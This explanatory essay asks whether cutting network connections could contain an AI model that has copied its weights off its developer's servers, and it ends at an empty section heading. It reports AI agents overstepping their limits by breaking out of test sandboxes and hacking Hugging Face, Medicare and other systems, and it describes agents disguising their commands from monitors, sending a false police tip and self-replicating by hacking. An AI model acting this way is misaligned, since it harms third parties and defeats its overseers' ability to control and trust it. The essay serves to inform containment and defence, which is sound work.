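# Could network shutdowns contain an AI model that has copied itself off its servers?

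## What has to be contained and where the internet can be cut

A trained AI model consists of a file of numbers, called its weights, and a fairly short program that computes with them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of the strongest commercial models keep the weights on servers they own or rent, so they can stop a model by shutting those servers down. That would no longer be enough if the model copied its weights to computers its developer does not control, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Other people would then have to stop it, and cutting network connections is one of the few measures that act on many machines at once. Nobody has yet had to do this to an AI model, but governments have cut off whole countries, companies have disconnected themselves by mistake, and police have cut criminals' connections to hijacked machines.

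A copy of a model is either running, meaning it is loaded on hardware and acting, or stored, meaning it is only a file on a disk. Containing a model means stopping its copies from spreading further and from coordinating with each other. Removing it means deleting or seizing every copy, including stored ones. A network cut can at best contain a model, because the file on a disconnected disk will still be intact a month later, and anyone who reconnects the computer or moves the disk to another machine can start the model again.

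### What a running copy needs

A model with 500 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. That fits on a cheap disk, but to run the model at any useful speed, the whole terabyte has to be in the processors' fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of it and draws up to 700 watts. Holding the weights would take thirteen H100s, which together would draw up to about nine kilowatts. Rounding each parameter to four bits shrinks the file to a quarter of its size and reduces the minimum to four chips, but makes the model somewhat worse. Small models can run on a gaming computer, but far fewer machines can run a large model than can store it.

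A network cut removes a running copy's connection but leaves its memory, processors and power, so the copy can go on computing. It needs the connection to send its weights elsewhere, exchange messages with other copies, break into new machines, and earn or spend money. The exception is a copy whose parts sit in several places and exchange data for every word of output, which halts at once if the network between those places is cut. Inside one data centre, the chips exchange data over local cables, which keep working when the building's outer link is cut. A thousand copies in one hall could therefore still act as a group, and only someone with access to the building or its electricity could stop them.

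### Breaking out, breaking in and escaping

In 2026 people used the word "escape" for several different events. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, used the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic" for agents that had got out of internal tests and hacked other companies. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) covered the OpenAI case. The main thing to know for containment is whether the developer could still switch the model off, and neither headline includes this.

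Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four types. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, as human hackers do. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment where the developer has placed the agent. Both have happened. The other two, full escape and what Sourbut calls insider infiltration, were still hypothetical when he wrote in October, though "perhaps nearby".

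Developers test agents in sandboxes. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, a sandbox is a walled-off virtual machine, hosted in the cloud, that carries out the steps the model chooses. The model itself normally runs on other servers, which hold its weights. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox has sent commands to places where they should not have gone, but it has not moved the weights and may not be close to reaching the servers that hold them.

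An AI agent can break into other organisations' systems without escaping a sandbox. Simonnet's *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* reviews the year's incidents and counts one sandbox escape, through a previously unknown flaw, and two cases in which agents reached other organisations' systems through live internet access that testers had left open.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, in July 2026, the models doing the reasoning ran on OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' code on the outside machines included a script that fetched a file of new commands every five seconds. Such a script receives no new commands without a model to write them. OpenAI could therefore end the activity by stopping its own models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) for the main model involved.

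After a full escape, the developer can no longer switch off the machines the model runs on. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* describes how someone or something copies the model out of the data centre, the model then runs on hardware its developer does not control, and further training removes its safety training. The essay separately discusses a rogue deployment inside the company, where the model runs unsupervised on the developer's own machines. That is also dangerous, but the developer can still switch those machines off.

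Goedecke's *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* describes a variant that needs no hijacked machines. An agent could post its weights on the public internet, and people who found the model useful would run it. Goedecke thinks it fair to call this escaping. It may be the worst case for a responder, because the people running the copies would want to keep them. Open-weight models are in that position from the day of release, since their developers publish the weights deliberately.

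As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a model copied its own weights out of its developer's control. In experiments, models have copied weights to other machines that researchers had prepared for the test. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 30 November 2026) sorts the year's headlines into four kinds, none of them about weights leaving: agents exploiting a hole in their containment, a misconfigured evaluation, a "host-trust handoff" in a case involving the coding tool Cursor, and an Anthropic study that used a honeypot (a decoy).

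How far "not confirmed" can be relied on depends partly on what outsiders have checked. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said its agents had obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories, among other things, from the platform. It also said the weights of the internal research models were locked down by 23 July, except for one little-used version that it found and shut down on 29 July. On 19 July, before that lockdown, agents had also gained administrator rights over a computing cluster at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) did not examine that episode because it covered events only up to 13 July. For the later days, the public has OpenAI's own account, and the company engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate the account's key findings.

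Simonnet notes that Anthropic and Meta did not detect smaller incidents at the time. Those incidents were found later, through a retrospective review of 141,000 evaluation runs and a notice from a testing partner. However, a terabyte of data is much harder to move unnoticed than a password, and some developers limit how much data can leave the servers that hold weights. This evidence makes an unnoticed escape look unlikely but does not rule it out.

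Agents can also spread without copying any model weights. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, stores what makes each agent distinct in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes, and sends every question to a language model, often one on a company's servers. The files are about twenty million times smaller than the terabyte above, and an agent can copy them to a new server in about a second. Copies that rely on a company's model may be numerous and a nuisance, but they stop working when the company refuses their requests, which doesn't require a network cut. It is hard to distinguish those requests from everyone else's, particularly if the agent uses stolen credentials. An agent can also switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight model on rented hardware. If it runs an open-weight model this way, closing an account with the model's developer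 won't stop it, and responders again have to contain the weights.

### The path of one packet

A copy running on a rented server in Virginia might send its weights to a hijacked home computer in Madrid. The home computer makes the first contact, because home routers normally drop connections that no device inside the home has requested. If its software has only the server's name, such as example.org, it looks up the numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). It sends a query to a resolver, a lookup server run by the home's internet provider or by a company such as Google. Unless the resolver has a recent answer stored, it queries a root server, one of those at the top of the system, to locate the servers responsible for .org. It then queries one of those about example.org and is directed to a server that holds the address. Deleting the name makes this lookup fail once the stored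 answers expire, but it doesn't affect software that has the numerical address written into it.

The server in Virginia then replies in packets, usually of 1,500 bytes or less, each marked with the addresses of sender and recipient. A terabyte fills nearly 700 million packets. Each packet starts inside the hosting company's network, which is an autonomous system, meaning that a single operator runs it and decides its routing. The provider in Madrid runs another. The internet consists of more than 70,000 such networks, and most pairs of them have no direct link.

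Networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The Madrid provider announces to its neighbours that it can reach a block of addresses, say the 256 addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. A neighbour that accepts the announcement may pass it on to its own neighbours, adding its network number to the list of networks on the path. The hosting company in Virginia eventually receives announcements for the block from several neighbours. Its routers choose one path, usually by commercial preference first and length second, and keep the others in reserve.

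Withdrawing a route reverses this process. The Madrid provider tells its neighbours that it no longer offers a path to the block, and they drop the path and tell their own neighbours. Some routers use backup paths until the withdrawal reaches those too. After that, a router along the way discards any packet sent to the block because it has no path for it. This cuts off incoming traffic to all 256 addresses, whoever is using them. Computers in Madrid can still send packets out, and although ordinary connections fail without replies, a one-way message may get through. Null-routing is more selective, because an operator sets its routers to discard all traffic to or from chosen addresses, down to a single one, and neighbouring addresses stay online.

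The packet may pass from one network to another at an internet exchange point, a site where many networks connect to shared equipment to exchange traffic. Large networks often connect by private cables instead, sometimes in the same building. The packet then travels to Spain as light through an undersea cable, which comes ashore at a landing station. If that cable fails, routers at both ends move the traffic to other cables, and the packet takes a longer route and arrives a little later. In Madrid, the provider carries it to equipment in the neighbourhood and then along a line into the home.

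| Where the path can break | Who can break it | What still works afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The name in DNS | The registry or registrar that manages the name; for its own users, the operator of a resolver | Connections by numerical address |
| The rented server | The hosting company | The running copy, if the company only blocks its traffic; a stored copy, if the company turns the server off |
| The route to a block of addresses | The network that announces the block | Traffic inside that network, and some one-way traffic out of it |
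| A single address, by null-routing | Any network on the path, for the traffic it carries | Paths that avoid that network |
| The exchange point | The exchange's operator | Private links and other exchanges |
| The undersea cable | The cable's owners; in practice also the states where it lands | Other cables, land lines and satellites |
| The home line | The internet provider, or anyone in the home | The copy itself, other machines in the home, and any mobile connection |

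Courts and governments can order most of these steps, but only from companies within their reach, and this path already runs through two countries.

Cuts near either end of a route are precise, so the responder has to know which machines hold copies. Cuts in the middle can be made without knowing this, but they affect everyone who shares the route, and they seldom stop the traffic by themselves because BGP redirects it over any other available path. A responder who knows little about where the copies are has to choose between missing some of them and disconnecting a great many people whose machines hold none.

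### Speed and completeness

Speed here means the time from the order to the cut, and completeness means the share of connections or machines actually cut. Either figure is of little use without the other, because the last part of a cut usually takes longest. An order might take nine tenths of a country's networks offline within minutes and need another day for most of the rest. Whether that counts as fast depends on what share has to be cut.

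Even a few surviving copies matter, because they can replicate. If a cut disables 99 of every 100 running copies and the rest can still find hardware, fewer than seven doublings restore the original number. The share of the public offline can also be a poor guide to the share of copies offline. A government that disconnects 95 per cent of households may leave banks, ministries and data centres connected, and a large model is more likely to be running in a data centre than in a home.

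Nobody has cut off an escaped model, so any estimate has to come from other kinds of events. Ordinary outages, in which an operator's error or a broken cable takes a network down, show how quickly routes disappear once the technical cause is in place. Because nobody has to give or obey an order, these outages suggest something like a lower limit on the time a deliberate cut would take. State shutdowns include the slower human part, since officials must decide and operators must comply. They also show how much a government leaves connected when it is trying to silence its citizens. Isolating machines is a different aim, and a government afraid of a model might accept more damage or act more cautiously.

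Botnet takedowns are the best evidence on how many machines defenders can find and reach when somebody is working against them. A botnet is a set of hijacked machines controlled together, often spread over many countries, and its operators try to get it back after a takedown. But botnet software is small enough to run on almost any computer, and it simply follows its code between instructions from its operators. A running copy of a large model would need scarce hardware, which should make it easier to find, but it could change its plans during a takedown, which no botnet program has been able to do by itself.

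## How fast copies could spread

How long a model takes to copy itself depends first on the size of its file and the speed of the connection. File sizes come in bytes, connection speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

Sending a terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for a rented server, and about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. Home connections are far slower, and many providers sell much less upload speed than download speed. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, is about 15 gigabytes and takes 100 minutes to upload from a home connection at 20 megabits per second.

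| File | Home upload, 20 Mbit/s | Server, 1 Gbit/s | Server, 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 GB (30 billion parameters at 4 bits) | 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 119 GB (Qwen3.5-122B) | 13 hours | 16 minutes | 95 seconds |
| 1 TB (500 billion parameters at 16 bits) | 4.6 days | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

Researchers used Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in one of the experiments below. Other open-weight models are much larger. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 700 gigabytes as published. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter.

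These times are minimums. Connections seldom run at full speed for hours, and the receiving disk can also limit the transfer. A hard disk that writes 200 megabytes a second needs 83 minutes to store a terabyte, however fast the connection is. After the transfer, a person or a program still has to install the software that runs the model and load the weights into the processors' memory.

### Slowing the first copy

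A developer can make a model's first transfer off its servers very slow by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. Customers will hardly notice, because a language model's normal output is tiny compared with its weights. Servers that generate 10,000 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) a second send out roughly 40 kilobytes of plain text a second. A terabyte would take more than nine months to send at that rate. A limit of ten megabits per second would lengthen the transfer from 2.2 hours to nine days. A model that used only a tenth of that limit, to avoid standing out, would need three months.

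The model could cut this time to a quarter by rounding its weights to four bits before sending them. The limit also has to cover every connection out of the data centre, including those that developers use for backups and for moving weights between sites, which have to carry large files. It delays only the first copy, because later copies start from outside machines whose connections the developer doesn't control. It doesn't delay the spread of an open-weight model, whose weights are already public.

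Once a copy is outside, transfer time limits growth less than the table suggests. If a hundred machines are ready to receive the file, each can pass on the pieces it already has while it receives the rest, as file-sharing programs such as BitTorrent do. The last machine then has the whole file soon after the first. Growth depends more on how fast a model can get access to suitable machines and start running on them.

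### Copying by hacking

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested the whole process in more than 1,000 runs. They gave an agent on one machine a single instruction to break into a second machine and set up a working copy of a model there. They recorded how far each run got through eight steps, from finding the target to starting the copy, and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered questions.

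Many runs ended early because the model refused to do it. Palisade's headline rates leave those runs out. That is the right choice for estimating what a model could do if it tried, but it makes a large difference for some models:

| Model that did the work | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
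| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models copied their own weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the Claude and GPT weights on their own servers, so those models could not copy themselves and installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their rates measure how well they can install a large model on a hijacked machine.

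Older models could break in but struggled to copy the model and get it running. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs and found the model's files in 35, but it copied them in only eight and ended with a working model in two. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the files in 35 of 36 runs. Most of that improvement was in ordinary system administration, such as moving a very large file and getting difficult software to start.

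Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one prompt. It broke into the second server, installed itself and started the new copy, which did the same to the third server, and that copy did the same to the fourth. Nobody intervened, and the three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports an average of about 50 minutes per successful hop. At two bytes per parameter, the model's file is 54 gigabytes, which takes about seven minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. If the servers had connections of about that speed, the model spent most of the 50 minutes breaking in and setting up the new copy.

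In this test each copy made only one successor. If every copy kept trying, the number of copies would grow exponentially, and the doubling time (the time in which the number of running copies doubles if nothing is done) would depend on how often attempts succeed. Suppose each attempt takes a time *t* and succeeds with probability *p*. After each round of attempts there are 1 + *p* times as many copies as before, so

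doubling time = *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *p*)

With *t* at 50 minutes, the doubling time is just under an hour at a success rate of 81 per cent, about two hours at 33 per cent and about ten hours at 6 per cent. Success rates fell along the chain in Palisade's other tests. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs on the first hop, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third, although the targets also differed. If the model had only one try at each hop, it would get through all three about once in a thousand times, but outside a test, a copy that failed could try again.

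All of these doubling times assume an endless supply of easy targets. The researchers had planted one weakness in each test machine, which also stored login details where an intruder could find them. None had the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally use. The agent knew the target's address, and every target had processors able to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have such processors, are reachable and are easy to break into, but they did not test that step.

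The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has followed the same abilities for longer but measures each one separately. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has tasks such as obtaining computing power, getting weights out of a server and installing a model elsewhere. According to Air and colleagues, AISI found that success rates rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, and saw no model try to replicate unprompted. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the improvements appear only in controlled, simplified environments. Its results for the five best models date from the third quarter of 2025, before the release of the Claude and GPT models that did best in Palisade's test.

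AISI says that a model that fails some of the benchmark's tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but that a model that passes all of them might still be unable to do the whole job. Palisade's results support this, since Claude Opus 4 could carry out most steps but almost every run failed at some step.

### A worm that runs on its victims' machines

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reported a longer test with more varied targets in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Theirs used an open-weight model, small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), to plan how to get into each machine. They released it on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and left it alone for seven days. They repeated this 15 times. On average,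 the worm gained elevated access to 23 machines and copied itself to 20. It produced up to seven generations of copies.

Going from one machine to 21 in a week takes a little over four doublings, or about one every day and a half. Growth was probably faster at the start, because a worm on a network of 33 machines soon has few left to try. Even so, this is far slower than Palisade's 50 minutes, and it may be closer to what a small model would manage against varied machines that nobody had set up for the same one-step attack.

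The worm installed the model's weights only on infected machines with a GPU. On weaker machines it installed just the agent program, which sent queries to an infected machine that had the weights. A responder who counted infected machines would therefore overestimate the number of running copies of the model. The responder could disable the agent on many machines by cutting their links to the few machines that ran the model, but disconnecting the whole company from the internet would leave those internal links working.

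The researchers had given every machine at least one common weakness, and nobody defended the network during the test. But they also deliberately left out anything that would have hidden the worm. Such a worm could keep spreading after known flaws are patched, because it can learn to exploit new ones. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a fixed set of flaws, so patching them stopped it. The AI worm read security advisories while it ran and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only in 2026, after its model's training data ended.

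### Cheap devices in homes

Palisade's method needs machines with data-centre processors, and Guan's worm needs at least some machines with a GPU. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, examined whether a model could run without either. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each and spread one open-weight model, Google's Gemma4-26B, across them. Each box had four gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model, so each held some of the model's layers and passed its results to the next box.

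The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, which is about 34,000 tokens a day, or perhaps 25,000 words. The agents in Palisade's runs sometimes filled their entire context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, during a single attempt. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their estimate as a day or more per copy. The file, 13 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, would take about an hour and a half to send over a 20-megabit upload connection, so the model's slow text generation probably accounts for most of the remaining time.

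Two other tests measured skill. In one, a model with nine billion parameters installed and ran a model on eight of nine kinds of hardware, which ranged from a small hobbyist board to a Mac and a powerful gaming card. In the other, a model had to spread through a network of eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. This task was much easier than a real one because the testers had removed some security measures, as Reuters reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) specifies that the devices' debugging port required no password, and Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound for that reason.

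GLM-5.2 is too large for TV boxes, and the models that fit on them still make mistakes when they try to do all the steps in a row. *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes this as a race between two lines, one for the largest model that fits and one for the least capable model that can do the job. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect the lines to meet at the end of 2026. Their forecast is for small models reaching GLM-5.2's level of skill in the easy test, and small replicators that work outside a laboratory would come some time later.

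Saxton tested a much smaller model, with one billion parameters and a file size of 768 megabytes, on the single-board computer that controls part of his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules but also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's test by one person proves little, but it illustrates the trade-off between how quickly a model can be copied and how capable it is. A home connection could send the file in about five minutes, but a model of that size has trouble with even a short list of devices.

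A model split across fifteen TV boxes in different homes would also be unusually easy to stop by cutting network connections, because taking one box offline stops the model unless a spare box already holds the same layers.

### The objection from size

Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the sceptics' view that AI models are too large to move efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power to run on their own. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters that running a small model on cheap TV boxes was not a security crisis. He called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that within a year or sooner AI could take over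 the entire internet with a persistent botnet.

A model's file size would do little to slow its spread. A 15-gigabyte file is no larger than many video games that people download at home every day. A terabyte is slow to transfer mainly over home connections. Moving it between two well-connected data centres takes minutes or hours, and a large model has to run in a data centre anyway.

The sceptics also expect the transfers to reveal a model, but that depends on where it is. It would be very unusual for a TV box to upload many gigabytes to other people's TV boxes, and according to Stanciuc, Anthropic's researchers think that internet providers could detect this and quarantine the affected customers. In a data centre used for AI, however, engineers move model files all the time. Palisade's agents used several tools for the transfer, and in some runs they downloaded the weights from Hugging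 Face instead of uploading them from the attacking machine, so a responder who watched only for large uploads would have missed those copies.

The shortage of processors is a much stronger objection, and Anthropic's own figures support it. The Kimwolf botnet took over more than two million devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes. Stanciuc reports that a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Forty H100s have enough memory for three copies of a terabyte model. A model that took over two million such devices would gain less computing power than a company can rent from a cloud provider, though it would also gain two million internet connections. Zhou and Freeman suggest that small models might use those connections to try to take over processors in data centres, but nobody has shown a small model doing this.

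Small models are easy to copy between machines, but so far they have spread only through researchers' test networks, which were undefended and easy to break into. Models can break into real, defended organisations, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face in July 2026. But the models behind those agents are among the strongest in existence, and their weights sit on OpenAI's servers. For a copy to spread through defended networks, either small models would have to improve or a strong model would have to be stolen, and the stolen model would still need scarce hardware to run.

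Martin is right that none of this amounts to an immediate crisis, but his assessment may not hold a year from now. Success on Palisade's test rose from 6 to 81 per cent between two Claude models released nine months apart. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was more cautious in the same story, saying that the likelihood of models spreading on their own is unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

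Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control. The difference matters less than it seems to network responders, because copies released by a criminal would spread in the same way. The criminal could also pay for servers and restart copies after a network shutdown.

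### Slammer

The Slammer worm, the fastest-spreading of its time, was small enough to fit in a single packet of 404 bytes. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had patched the summer before. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had infected at least 75,000 machines, more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the internet.

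*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains why Slammer spread so fast. Earlier worms such as Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply. Slammer fit in one packet, which it sent to random addresses without waiting, so only the bandwidth of the infected machines limited it. A machine with a 100-megabit connection could in theory send 30,000 copies a second. The same connection would take 20 minutes to send one 15-gigabyte model, which is about 37 million times as large as Slammer.

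The next table shows how long one copy would take to become 1,000, and to reach Slammer's 75,000, if growth never slowed. It assumes three days for Zhou and Freeman's "days".

| Case | Doubling time | 1,000 copies | 75,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| Code Red, 2001 | 37 minutes | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Air and colleagues, every hop succeeds | 50 minutes | 8 hours | 14 hours |
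| Air and colleagues, one in three succeeds | 2 hours | 20 hours | 33 hours |
| Guan and colleagues, average over a week | 1.6 days | 16 days | 26 days |
| Zhou and Freeman, at three days | 3 days | 30 days | 7 weeks |

Growth always slows eventually, as Slammer's did after about three minutes, when its traffic clogged the networks it was using. A large model would run short of processors long before it reached 75,000 copies, so the right-hand column is least realistic for the two Palisade rows. The early doubling times in those rows are more plausible, and they are at least several hundred times as long as Slammer's. Removing copies would slow growth further, by an amount that depends on how fast responders find them.

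That difference gives people time to act, which they did not have in 2003. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. Moore and colleagues found that this freed up bandwidth but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could. If the number of copies doubled every two hours, a block after one hour would come before the first doubling.

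Blocking a model's transfers would be harder than blocking Slammer, though. All of Slammer's packets went to one port (a number that identifies which program on the receiving computer a packet is for). Little else on the internet used that port, so operators could discard everything sent there while disrupting almost no other traffic. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. A model's weights can travel over the same encrypted connections that people use for web pages and for managing servers.

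A model might also write a small conventional worm to take over machines within minutes or hours, then send its weights only to those with suitable processors. None of these experiments tested that, but Guan's worm already put its agent program on many machines and its model on fewer. Control over other people's machines could grow much faster than the number of model copies, which is what the table's doubling times for AI models describe.

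Slammer was at least easy to notice, because it caused flight cancellations and cash machine outages on its first day. Moore and colleagues thought that if the worm had stopped sending after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found. A model that makes one copy a day would cause even less disturbance at first, and its slowness would not help responders until they knew it was there.

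## Noticing an escape and ordering a cut

Responders first have to notice that something is wrong (detection). They then usually work out which model is responsible and where it is running (attribution), though they sometimes act without knowing this. Next, someone with the authority to order the cut has to do so (decision). The speed of a shutdown measures only the time taken to carry out that order (execution).

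### The Hugging Face incident by date

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is unusually well documented. OpenAI published times for the main events. Wijk and colleagues, from Redwood Research and METR (a non-profit that studies risks from AI models), reconstructed what the agents did from the agents' own messages. The agents got out through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI's test machines shared.

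| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent attacks Artifactory to reach the internet and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
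| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage. OpenAI takes Artifactory offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
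| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises a further alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. On 27 June its responders traced an alert to the right test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but they decided to let the activity continue. After an alert on 5 July, they focused mainly on closing the flaw the agents had used. The agents found another way out less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online.

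On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also took control of the machine that Artifactory ran on. OpenAI had blocked all new runs of the test by the next day. It also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. Most of the cut took about a day, but OpenAI needed ten days to shut down the last version of the model, even though every copy was on OpenAI's own systems.

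Hugging Face was faster, locking the agents out about two days after their first command. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and the company closed the flaw, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines without yet knowing who the attacker was. It lost some time because commercial AI models refused to analyse requests that contained real attack code. It switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

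Hugging Face could protect its own servers without knowing who was attacking them, but only OpenAI could stop the models. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, as a customer worried about its own data. The companies realised three days later that OpenAI's models were behind it, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. By then the attack had been over for a week. Luck probably played a part in its ending, because most of the agents on the message board had stopped early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but do not know why.

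### Incidents that took months to surface

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of runs. It emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September, but used an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

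Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports Australia's complaint that OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. The other 29 days are harder to excuse, because the company knew about the breach and had only to disclose it. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

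Anthropic had a similar delay. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this group of incidents as having minimal real-world impact. Minor incidents are easier to miss and less urgent to report, so these delays probably overstate how long a serious attack would go unnoticed.

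But serious incidents can also stay hidden. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system. Anthropic missed it when it first reviewed its transcripts because the search left out some tests with internet access. The company noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

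OpenAI and Anthropic could make these searches because the transcripts were on their own servers. An escaped copy would leave its records on other people's machines, or keep none. The developer might notice the weights leaving, but after that a hosting company, an internet provider or a victim would probably see the first signs. Records can also be false. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious trials of the technique.

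How much such delays matter depends on how fast the model spreads. Guan's worm doubled every 1.6 days on average. At that rate, one copy would become about 30 in the eight days between the first command at Hugging Face and OpenAI's alert, and the number of copies would grow by only about a tenth in the five and a half hours after the alert. If copies doubled every two hours, one would become seven in those five and a half hours, and the shortage of hardware would limit growth well before the eight days were over.

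### Company emergency procedures

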